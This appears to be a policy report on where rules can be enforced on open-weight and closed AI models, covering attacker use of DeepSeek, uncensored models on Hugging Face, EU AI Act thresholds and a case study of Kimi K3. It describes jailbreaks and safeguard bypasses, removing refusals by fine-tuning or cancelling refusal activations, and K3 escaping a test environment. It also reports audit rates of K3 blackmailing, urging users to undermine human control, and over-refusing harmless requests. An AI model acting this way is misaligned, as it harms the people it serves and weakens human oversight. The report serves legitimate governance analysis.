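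In a November alert about ARTEX, the FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common choice on the attackers' systems, and attributed this to their capability, low cost and lack of observable guardrails. The alert also says that attackers using ARTEX caused serious harm, including stealing personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The Vanguard USA's account of the alert doesn't specify which model those attackers used.

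These cases show that attackers used an open-weight model, but not that they needed its weights to be public. ARTEX also works with closed models, and DeepSeek offers its models through its own service, which anyone can use without downloading the weights. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* says only that Vapor Panda may have run models on its own systems. DeepSeek could have intervened only if the group used its service.

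Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found another case, in which the attacker did use the service. A Chinese-speaking hacker connected an AI agent directly to DeepSeek's servers. The agent chose targets and tried to attack them on its own, but didn't fully compromise any. The hacker had more success with conventional methods, stealing data from three organisations. The case supports the view that the direct harm from AI agents can be small, although Unit 42 thinks the agent's attacks failed only narrowly.

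The same hacker had tried OpenAI's models. OpenAI's safeguards blocked requests that broke its rules, and its systems disabled an account that it believes belonged to the hacker. Unit 42 thinks controls like these probably led the hacker to choose a more permissive model. Cisco Talos likewise saw one attacker abandon a restricted model for an uncensored one, which completed the task. A service's safeguards can therefore limit misuse of its own model but prevent much less harm overall when attackers can switch to a similarly capable model, which could be open-weight or a closed model with weak safeguards.

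The evidence of harm is stronger for image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. The ability to modify the models is central to this harm, and filtering can't fix versions already in circulation. The claim that open weights cause little measurable harm is therefore much more convincing for cyberattacks than for AI in general.

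### Correcting a model after release

The most lasting difference between open and closed models is that a developer can correct a closed model everywhere at once. Keeping Claude's weights private didn't stop attackers from using it to carry out a large cyber campaign. But after discovering the campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts involved, expanded its detection systems and strengthened its other controls, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*.

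DeepSeek can't update copies of V4 Pro that people have already downloaded. Its August version was safer, but the jailbreaks that FAR.AI's testers used against the April version will keep working on every unchanged copy of that version.

ARTEX shows how little withdrawing files can achieve once they are public. It is a program rather than a model, but people can copy both the same way. Its developer withdrew the original code on 8 October because of reports of abuse. Vapor Panda started using it nine days later, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 copies running on systems exposed to the internet.

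Central control helps only if the company notices the problem and acts on it, and a company with weak safeguards may leave a known flaw in place for months.

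## Where a rule can still be enforced after release

A regulator or licensor that wants to stop a harmful use of a released model has to find someone who can stop it. For a closed model that is the developer, but for an open-weight model it could be the hub that distributes the files, a host that runs the model, a company that builds an application on it, someone who modified it, or the user.

### How one order cut off every user of a closed model

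Anthropic released two versions of its strongest model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. The order covered those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

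The government imposed the controls after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

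No customer kept a working copy in the meantime, and everyone who came back to Fable 5 got the new classifier. Sometimes a government request is enough, without an order. Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners.

A government can also use this power badly. Anthropic complied with the order but argued that a narrow bypass didn't justify withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people. It reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight series. Anthropic wanted the order lifted, so someone else should check these results. If they are right, the order removed a well-guarded model for 19 days while a less guarded one that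 could produce the same exploit stayed available. No order could have withdrawn the copies of Kimi that people had already downloaded, and American export rules generally don't cover material its publisher has made freely available to everyone.

### What a hub can remove

A hub can delete a model or suspend the account that uploaded it, and ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* lists both powers. But the hub first has to learn that the model breaks its rules. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that Hugging Face didn't proactively restrict uncensored models and usually acted only when a user reported one.

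To count such models on the site, Lin and colleagues gathered 17,104 text models, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored", and trained a program to classify them by what they were built from. A model fine-tuned on data stripped of refusals, for example, is probably uncensored even if it isn't labelled that way on its page. By July 2025 the program had identified 11,598 uncensored models. Lin and colleagues then tested a sample of models with 55 harmful prompts. The 84 uncensored models answered 69% of the prompts without refusing, compared with 23% for the 22 ordinary models.

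The total of 11,598 is similar to 10a Labs' later count of 12,360 repositories, but it includes models that nobody had tampered with. The most downloaded model, at nearly 20 million, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral published without any safety mechanisms. Another popular entry, R1 1776, is a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American company Perplexity altered to remove Chinese political censorship. About three-quarters of the total were compressed copies of other models.

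Only 1,916 of the models, or 16.52%, carried a flag reading "Not-For-All-Audiences". Hugging Face's guidelines, which ConductAtlas quotes, let uploaders add the flag themselves, so Lin and colleagues are probably wrong to treat it as a sign that Hugging Face had identified a breach of its policy. The site's staff also ask for the flag. In *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*, an employee, no-mad, asked a model's owner to put it on the model's page. Visitors to a flagged page see a warning that they can click through, and the files remain available.

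The 16.52% therefore measures labelling, and uploaders supplied some of the labels. The study could count only models still on Hugging Face, so we cannot tell from it how many uncensored models the site had deleted. To measure moderation, a researcher would have to record new uploads every day and track how many disappear, and how soon.

Deletion wouldn't make all these models unavailable. Lin and colleagues searched five other hubs and found 3,826 of the models, a third of the total, on at least one. OpenCSG had 2,473 and ModelScope had 1,670. These are minimum figures because the search relied on authors' and models' names and would miss renamed copies. After Lin and colleagues reported their findings, OpenCSG and another Chinese hub, WiseModel, promised to improve their services.

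A government can push a model hub to tighten its rules. Australia's online safety standard has covered platforms that distribute generative models since 22 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued eSafety Commissioner regulatory guidance for compliance with Online Safety Industry Standard*. Hugging Face changed its terms after eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, raised concerns about its compliance. The new terms require account holders to take steps to prevent others from using their uploaded models to make child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, as Cyber Daily reported.

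Because the new terms apply to all account holders, a regulator in one country has changed a community rule for uploaders everywhere. The change is only formal, though, until Hugging Face checks what uploaders do. The Australian standard also places fewer duties on hubs than its drafters first intended. eSafety's *Post consultation changes to the DIS Standard* (2024) lists duties that no longer apply to model distribution platforms, such as running a programme to develop safety technology. eSafety dropped these duties because respondents had called some of the obligations disproportionate and infeasible.

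Enforcement failures at a hub are at least easy to see, because anyone can search the site, find a model that breaks the rules and check a month later whether it is still there.

### Models of real people

The most thorough clean-up by a hub so far involved image models. People can fine-tune an image model on photographs of one person so that it generates new pictures of them, then share the result as a small add-on file. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) found almost 35,000 of these deepfake variants available to download, mainly on Civitai, a hub for image models. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Ninety-six percent of the variants depicted women, and many showed signs of being intended for intimate images. The targets included Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers as well as celebrities.

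Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after payment companies put pressure on the site and the United States passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes research by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, who found that Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models. This suggests that a hub can enforce a ban on a large scale when it stands to lose its income. Payment companies had more influence over Civitai than any licensor is known to have had over a hub.

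About 5,000 of the models Civitai deleted, at most a tenth of the total, reappeared on Hugging Face, the largest alternative. Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions about whether it would moderate them. Other deleted models may have moved to sites that nobody checked, and people who had already downloaded a model could keep using it. But the ban probably made the deleted models harder to find, since most of them didn't reappear on Hugging Face.

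### Hosts and the hub's own servers

A host can do much more than a hub because it sees each request and can filter it. It can forbid a use in its terms, and a government can fine the host or order it to stop offering a model. Either kind of rule affects all the host's customers at once, unless they leave.

Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, small web applications written by users that let visitors try a model in a browser. Many run on Hugging Face's own hardware. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study for the European research group AI Forensics, examined the most popular Spaces in 14 categories. It used a language model to analyse the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these checked their output for harmful material, and none checked what users submitted.

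Hugging Face's policy prohibits sexual content made without the subject's explicit consent. But when Bouchaud and Semenzin tested nine leading image-editing models on a picture of a person who didn't exist, seven edited the picture to undress the person after a single request, with no jailbreak.

To find out what visitors wanted, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces that returned an error message to every request. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture (about 61% of all requests), and 6.7% targeted a minor.

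Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because they hadn't advertised their Spaces as sexual. It could also be too high, because removing exact duplicates wouldn't catch someone who got an error and reworded the request. The figure also doesn't cover the many Spaces that don't edit images. Even so, demand for abusive images was clearly substantial, and hardly any of the Spaces' authors had added a filter to block them.

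This failure would be relatively easy to fix. Hugging Face could run one filter across all the image Spaces on its servers instead of relying on each author to add one. A researcher could check the effect within a day by resending the same test requests. Neither is possible for copies of the same models on private machines.

### Companies that build applications

Many people use applications whose makers choose the model for them. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored open-weight models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play, the most common service, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code.

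Almost half of the 52 applications made commercial use of a model whose licence restricted such use. This breached business terms rather than safety terms, but it could still give a licensor grounds to act against the company. 71% of the applications also offered ordinary or closed models alongside the uncensored ones. Muah.AI, a role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, gave its higher-paying subscribers access to GPT-4. OpenAI could presumably cut off such a customer, and that threat might be more effective than a lawsuit over an open-weight licence.

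Governments have begun to act against applications directly. In September 2025 Australia's regulator, eSafety, took enforcement action against a provider of "nudify" services, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. Medianet (2025) quotes the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, as saying the provider had no safeguards against the creation of child sexual exploitation material and even marketed features that invited it. Cyber Daily reports that the provider then blocked access from Australia. The block covered only one company's service, and people elsewhere could presumably still use it, even on photographs of Australians.

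It can be hard to find out which model an application uses. Lin and colleagues checked settings pages, online discussions and network traffic, but could identify the models behind only 65 of 188 candidate applications. Muah.AI had renamed its models "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)". A rule about what an application does is easier to enforce than a rule about which model it uses, because an inspector can test the application without identifying the model.

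Some applications have no operator to inspect. Lin and colleagues found 229 open-source projects on GitHub that used uncensored models. Most were for running a model on the user's own machine for harmless purposes, and only 14 were for malicious services. GitHub can remove such a project, but people who have already installed it can keep using it.

### When does someone who modifies a model become responsible for it?

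The EU AI Act places most of its duties on a model's provider, normally the company that trained it. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies the model usually becomes a provider too if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

Hardly any removal of safeguards comes close to this line. Training Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a modifier would have to use about 10^24. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens of text (an invented but generous figure for undoing refusals) would take:

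6 × (32 × 10^9) × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^18 FLOP

That is roughly 500,000 times too little. Some methods need no training, because they find the part of the model's internal activity that produces refusals and cancel it. In Lin and colleagues' sample, models altered this way answered 68% of harmful prompts, compared with 13% for the originals. Even restoring filtered knowledge about viruses in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models used only about 0.4% of the original computation.

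The test makes more sense as a way to decide who has built a new model. A company that spends a third of the original computation is probably large enough to write documentation and run evaluations, while a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records may not be. But computation is a poor measure of added risk. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which most techniques for improving a finished model raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

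Williams and colleagues propose a different test, based partly on intent. It would apply only to people who modify a model that the law already regulates. They would have duties if they knowingly and significantly altered its safeguards, or if they had other reasons, such as a warning from the original developer, to believe that their changes could create an unacceptable risk. They would have to register with the authorities and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that they had taken measures to reduce it.

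The condition about safeguards would cover removing a model's refusals, however little computation that took. Proving intent should often be easy, because people who publish uncensored models tend to advertise them as uncensored. Finding the person behind the account could be much harder, and someone who deliberately removed a model's safeguards is unlikely to register voluntarily. A hub could help by refusing to list a modified version of a regulated model without proof of registration.

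The proposal's effect also depends heavily on which models the law already regulates. If it applied only to models above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it would miss most uncensored models, since many come from small models such as Mistral's. If it applied to every general-purpose model, it could burden thousands of hobbyists and companies. Williams and colleagues point out that the number of businesses using Microsoft's service for adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023.

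Williams and colleagues don't recommend imposing these duties yet. They would begin with voluntary guidance and require the original developers to consider how others might modify their models. Governments would then monitor whether modified models cause enough harm to justify further rules. This cautious approach depends on developers' ability to limit modifications, and they acknowledge that many of the possible duties on developers would be impractical for open models. Evidence of harm may also be slow to arrive, since news reports rarely establish whether the model involved in an incident had been modified.

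A licence can forbid people who modify a model from removing its safeguards, as Meta's does for Llama 4. The takedown of Heretic's copies suggests that a licensor can sometimes frighten a named project into complying. Neither licences nor the EU's compute test seems likely to stop someone who publishes under a pseudonym.

### Users and the EU's new ban

Laws on harmful conduct apply to users whichever model they use and however they obtained it. A licence may also apply, but few victims would think to complain to the company that trained the model. If the conduct is a crime, the police are a more obvious contact.

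Several of the newest laws concern intimate images. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise producing or altering sexually explicit material of a person without consent and then making it public. The American Take It Down Act also covers publication, and it requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Police can use these laws when an image circulates, even if the offender made it with a private copy of a model. If the offender never shares the image, the victim will probably never know it exists.

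From 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act also prohibits systems designed to create intimate images without consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this, according to Bouchaud and Semenzin. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and applies both to companies that develop the systems and to people who use them to create such material. It is too early for any record of enforcement.

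The requirement for reasonable safeguards matters most for open-weight models. A company that offers an image editor to the public can no longer defend itself in the EU just by saying that it didn't design the editor for abuse. Most of the Spaces that Bouchaud and Semenzin examined might fail this requirement, although regulators would have to decide whether Hugging Face or each Space's author was responsible.

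The ban may have less effect on downloaded weights. The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which adds components such as an interface, so a file of weights on a hub might not count as a system. The Act also generally excludes personal, non-professional use from its duties for users of AI systems. Authorities may therefore have to rely on national criminal law against someone who makes these images at home.

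### Banning a model by name

A government that distrusts a developer can ban that developer's models by name, at least in places the government controls. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek in January 2025 to stop processing Italians' data, and Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government devices a few days later. The White House has reportedly considered banning particular Chinese models.

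Whether such a ban makes sense depends on what it is meant to prevent. If the worry is that a Chinese company will collect users' data, the government should ban the company's app and service, because an American host can run the same weights without sending DeepSeek anything. If the worry is political slant or insecure code, changing the host doesn't help much, since NIST and CrowdStrike found these problems in the weights. A ban would then have to cover every copy that a host or contractor uses.

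But copies can be released under new names. Perplexity's R1 1776 is derived from a DeepSeek model, but its name doesn't mention DeepSeek, and Perplexity altered the political behaviour that might have justified a ban. A ban that names only DeepSeek's own releases would not cover it. A ban on all derivatives would require buyers to trace each model's ancestry, and Lin and colleagues found that model pages often lacked the necessary information. Bans are therefore easiest to enforce in government contracts, where the seller has to certify what it is supplying and can lose the contract for lying.

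Employers have trouble enforcing even simple bans. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, of whom 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. That figure includes organisations that had only a suspicion, and one employee was enough for an organisation to count. It doesn't measure how much use the bans prevented.

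Governments can also control the chips that models run on. A host needs expensive hardware to serve the largest models to many customers, and chips are much harder to copy than files. Customs officers can also stop a shipment. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. But chip controls only limit how much AI a host can run. They don't make any model refuse a harmful request, and they have almost no effect on small models that run on an ordinary laptop.

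### Do restrictions push use out of sight?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions can make matters worse. If people lose access to a monitored service and have no good alternative, some will turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers or copies of models on private machines. The authorities then know less about how people use AI, and the risk may not have fallen.

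Gomes's evidence is mostly indirect. The smuggling case shows that people evade controls on chips, but chips, unlike free files, are scarce and valuable. The Gartner survey concerns public AI tools that employers had prohibited, and it doesn't compare those employers with ones that allowed the tools. Neither source follows a group of users before and after a model became unavailable.

The June order doesn't clearly provide this comparison. Dawn reported that it increased interest in open models, especially Chinese ones, and the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. But the order didn't arrive until 12 June, so most of the fall probably came earlier. Dawn also mentions the rising price of closed models. A better test would compare daily traffic on OpenRouter for the weeks before 12 June, the 19 days without Fable 5, and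 the weeks after its return.

More direct evidence of displacement comes from Civitai, where about 5,000 of at least 50,000 deleted models reappeared on Hugging Face. Unit 42 and Cisco Talos have also observed individual attackers moving to more permissive models after a refusal. How much this displacement matters depends on how well the restricted service was protecting people.

Suppose a service receives 100 harmful requests and answers eight of them, about the rate at which CAISI's American reference models complied with jailbroken requests. The government closes the service, and 20 of the 100 requests move to an uncensored model that answers them all. The number of harmful answers rises from eight to 20. Now suppose the service had no filters and answered 90 of the 100. Closing it would reduce the harmful answers from 90 to 20, even with the same amount of displacement. (Apart from the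 eight, the numbers are invented.) Closing a service therefore reduces harmful answers only if:

share of requests that move × share answered at the new place < share answered before

On this calculation, displacement is a serious objection to cutting off a well-guarded model such as Fable 5, especially if other models can do the same harmful tasks. It is a weak objection to closing a nudify service or deleting deepfake variants, because nearly every request to them already succeeded. The calculation treats all harmful answers as equally bad and leaves out the value of legitimate use, so it can't settle any particular case. Restricting a model much more dangerous than the alternatives could be justified even if many users moved to them.

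Gomes proposes keeping weights widely available and building the controls into hardware. Chips would prove what they were running, and those that couldn't would face limits on how much computation they could do. This might work for large data centres in the future, but a great many chips already in use lack these features, and Gomes accepts that older hardware is a problem. The approach would also require chips to report on their owners, which raises civil liberties concerns.

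Gomes also describes a compromise in which a government restricts some access but subsidises a monitored alternative. This would probably reduce displacement among people with legitimate needs, such as a security team that has lost its usual model, but it would do little to retain people who want to avoid monitoring.

### Which points reach the most use?

Nobody has measured how much AI use each of these enforcement points covers, so the ranking below is a judgement. It assumes that most people use AI through an application or a host, because that is easier than running a model themselves, and it could change if private use is larger than it appears. Of the points in the table, only chip controls always take much skill to evade, and they don't affect a model's behaviour.

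| Rank by use reached | Point of enforcement | Share of use reached (judgement) | Skill needed to evade (judgement) | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hosts | Large, especially for the biggest models | Almost none to switch hosts; considerable to run a large model privately | Outside testers send requests and get harmful answers |
| 2 | Application makers | Large among ordinary users | Almost none, if a similar application exists | Complaints, advertisements and tests |
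| 3 | Hubs | Most new downloads, but no existing copies | Low, because other hubs hold many of the same files | Prohibited models remain on the site |
| 4 | Employers and government buyers | Moderate, limited to work | Almost none on a personal device | Audits and leaks |
| 5 | Chip suppliers | Indirect, through large hosts and developers | High, because it usually takes an organised operation | Customs seizures and prosecutions |
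| 6 | Individual users | All use in law, but very little in practice | Almost none if the user shares nothing | A victim finds the material |
| 7 | People who modify models | Small | Low for anyone able to modify a model | Uncensored copies appear under unknown names |

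## A worked case: Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. K3 was in effect a closed model for those eleven days, during which the British and American governments published a joint test of its hacking ability.

### What Moonshot published

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for each token, according to the model card in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Willison puts the download at 1.56 terabytes. A copy of the card on Dell's section of Hugging Face lists only one compatible Dell server, which uses Nvidia's B300 chips, so most users probably run K3 through a hosting provider.

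The card has long tables of results on coding, office work and vision, but no section on safety. It mentions refusals only in a footnote about Moonshot's own coding benchmark, which includes some cybersecurity and safety-related tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten of 80 tasks, GPT-5.5 refused three, and Claude Fable 5 refused one and switched to a fallback on 13. Moonshot gives no figure for K3. It reports the refusals to explain its rivals' scores, and treats refusing as a handicap.

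*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety checklist for open-weight model cards. Developers would report whether they repeated their safety tests after later stages of training, how often jailbreaks succeeded, and how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards. K3's card includes none of this. It links to a longer technical report, but someone choosing a model from the hub page would learn nothing about K3's safety.

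The licence, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* gives in full, bans no particular use but requires that use comply with applicable law. Its other conditions are commercial. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can use K3 commercially if its group has revenue above $20 million over 12 months. Very large products must display the model's name, as under Kimi K2's licence. Neither condition applies to internal use or to use through Moonshot's own products and "certified inference partners".

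Moonshot could use the hosting condition for safety by requiring filters in its agreements with large hosts, but the licence does not require it to do so.

### The rules on release day

In the EU, the main question is whether training K3 took more than 10^25 FLOP, the point at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The rough formula gives the amount of training text at which K3 would reach that line:

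10^25 ÷ (6 × 104 × 10^9) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

K3 probably exceeded the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since Moonshot trained the much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. It can't have exceeded it by much if ChinaTalk's figure of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest Chinese models is right. The Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models, and the hosting condition in K3's licence might have disqualified it anyway, because the exemption requires a licence that allows free use. The Act's duties already applied when the weights came out in July, but the Commission couldn't fine developers until 2 August, six days later.

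California's SB 53 didn't apply to K3, which would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the law's threshold. New York's law was not yet in force, and the White House's voluntary review left out open models. Inc. Russia reports that the White House accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips covered by an export ban and of training on the answers of an Anthropic model. Those accusations concern how Moonshot built K3, and the chip controls wouldn't have required the model to refuse any requests.

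China's *Interim Measures* applied to Moonshot's public service in mainland China, but not to copies that other people ran privately or abroad. The export controls in Announcement 48 were still three months away, and the draft exempts weights that are already public. According to Webster, Xi Jinping gave a speech the day after K3's launch that encouraged open source but also called for better measures against loss of control.

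| Rule | Did it apply to K3 on 27 July? | Did Moonshot follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of publishing safety results beside the weights | Yes, but voluntary | Not on the model card |
| Hugging Face content policy | Yes | Probably, since K3 is a general-purpose model |
| *Interim Measures* | Only to the service in mainland China | Unknown |
| EU AI Act | Yes, probably including the systemic-risk duties | Unknown |
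| SB 53 | No | Not applicable |

### What the tests found

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint government test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. One of its two main experiments, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can build working attacks from known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model, scored 24%. K3 never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

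The other experiment simulated a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most cyber-capable American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

One success in ten attempts is weak evidence about K3's usual success rate, which could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network was also easier to attack than a real one, because nobody was defending it, the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers had left a route through it. The result therefore applies best to small, poorly defended companies, and only once an attacker is already inside the network.

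K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. We can't conclude that closed models would have refused more, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. But Moonshot now knew, from a public source, that its model would help with attacks and was better at them than any open-weight model before it. Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 27 July and kept to that date.

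Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), a second outside test, similarly concludes that K3 may be closing the gap to the frontier on some long hacking tasks, though the best closed models keep a clear advantage. K3 had more trouble staying organised through a long attack and recovering from setbacks than with security knowledge. A skilled person directing the model could presumably make up for some of that.

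K3 looks much safer on ordinary chat requests. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents another developer's open-source models, ran the same safety tests on K3 for comparison. K3 scored 0.975 out of 1 for safety in multi-turn conversations, slightly above the developer's own model at 0.970, and also did better on over-refusal and on cyber and privacy questions. A model can therefore respond safely to chat questions about hacking and still carry out an attack when given tools and a task.

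On 6 August, ten days after the weights came out, the American company Frontier Security reported that K3 had escaped from a cybersecurity test environment developed by AISI. According to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say*, K3 accessed information outside the environment. Ding and Anderson add that it didn't try to break into other companies' websites, unlike some American models that summer.

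*China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Frontier Security took the escape as a sign that K3 lacked adequate cyber controls. Frontier Security also warned that other capable models could probably escape the same way, which suggests that the test environment was partly at fault. Closed models had escaped from tests too, so publishing the weights doesn't explain the behaviour.

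### One model on two services

Moonshot sells access to K3, and so do other hosts. The American host Together runs the official weights. Nvidia offers K3 as a trial service under Nvidia's own terms. The page for that service lists a "Modified MIT License", which is the name of K2's licence. It is unknown whether Nvidia filters K3's input or output.

The best evidence on hosts' safeguards comes from *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026). Agarwal ran the same tests on Moonshot's service, which had a filter, and on Together's, which had none. The table gives the rates from the audit's main text.

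| Test | Moonshot's service | Together's service |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailed someone in a simulated workplace | 4% | 22–26% |
| Tried to persuade users to undermine human control of AI | 7% | 95% |
| Refused unsafe requests | 98% | 86.5% |
| Refused harmless requests | 70% | 4% |

Most of the test's harmless requests, which its designers had written to sound dangerous, got an empty reply, evidently because Moonshot's filter blocked them. A business that needs answers to such requests has good reason to choose Together, but it would then lose whatever protection the filter gave.

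The differences in blackmail and persuasion are harder to attribute. K3 reasoned step by step on Moonshot's service, but Agarwal had switched reasoning off on Together's, so either the filter or the reasoning could have improved its behaviour. Running Together's copy with reasoning on would separate the two effects. K3 also often wrote that it was being tested. It did so in all 100 blackmail responses that Agarwal read himself, so the blackmail rates may not carry over to real work.

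One person carried out this audit, and it has not been peer reviewed. An appendix gives refusal figures of 44% for unsafe requests and 98% for harmless ones, which match neither service in the main text. The audit shows that two customers of "Kimi K3" can get very different behaviour, but its exact percentages need to be replicated.

### Copies on Hugging Face

Other people began to republish K3 almost immediately. By 29 July one uploader had posted a version under a new name with a sensitive-content label, though the label doesn't establish that anyone had removed the model's refusals. Another account has posted a set of the weight files with the model card from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. It is unknown how many copies have lost their refusals or whether Hugging Face has taken down any copies.

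Removing K3's refusals with the fine-tuning described earlier for K2 would take only about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The main obstacle is getting hardware with enough memory to hold the model. Hobbyists can alter a small model on a home computer, but for K3 they would have to rent servers. This should limit the number of modified versions, though one good version would be enough to make K3 widely available without refusals if hosts or other users copied it.

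### Coverage, adherence and persistence

For a single model, coverage is the share of its use that a rule applies to. The community rule in the table is the norm that developers publish safety results alongside the weights. The state rule is the refusal test in China's national standard, which assessors use for public services.

| | Community rule | State rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | Above 0% and below 100% |
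| Adherence | 0%, judged by the model card | Unknown |
| Persistence | Unknown | Unknown |
| Share of K3's use shaped | 0% | Unknown, but no more than its coverage |

The norm covers all use of K3 because every copy comes from the same release. But Moonshot put no safety results on the model card, so the norm had no effect on that use, however persistent the norm is. K3 still refuses most openly harmful requests, but because of Moonshot's training, not this norm.

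The Chinese test covers only public services in mainland China, and nobody has published what share of K3's use takes place there. Moonshot's service presumably had to pass an assessment, but the card doesn't report a result.

Agarwal's figures allow a rough estimate of reliability, the average safe-response rate weighted by use. If K3 refuses 98% of unsafe requests on Moonshot's service and 86.5% on Together's, the average across the two is between those rates, or about 92% if both services get equal use. Other hosts and modified copies could make the true average much lower, and the figures don't cover hacking by agents.

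### What changed with Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October and published its weights on 4 November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the next day. This time Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking ability. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and simulated practice tasks but kept the model's general coding skills. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability.

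On Moonshot's own benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* lists a score of 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 on what appears to be the same benchmark. The measures therefore moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it. Nobody has independently verified the scores.

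K3.1 Pro is still better at hacking than K3, by Moonshot's own account. It scored 74.7% on ExploitBench in Moonshot's tests, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. The governments' 32% for K3 comes from a separate run, so comparing it with 74.7% doesn't reliably measure the improvement. But the release raised the level of hacking ability that anyone can download, though by less than it might have.

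ITHome reports that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, which also limits what the filtering could do. Leaving cyber material out of the later training would stop the model from gaining some new skills, but it wouldn't remove what K3 had already learned. In the filtering experiments on biology, the durable results came from models that had never seen the material. Someone with the weights of K3.1 Pro may therefore be able to restore the missing 9.5 points with fairly little training, and K3 itself remains available.

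### Why Moonshot changed course

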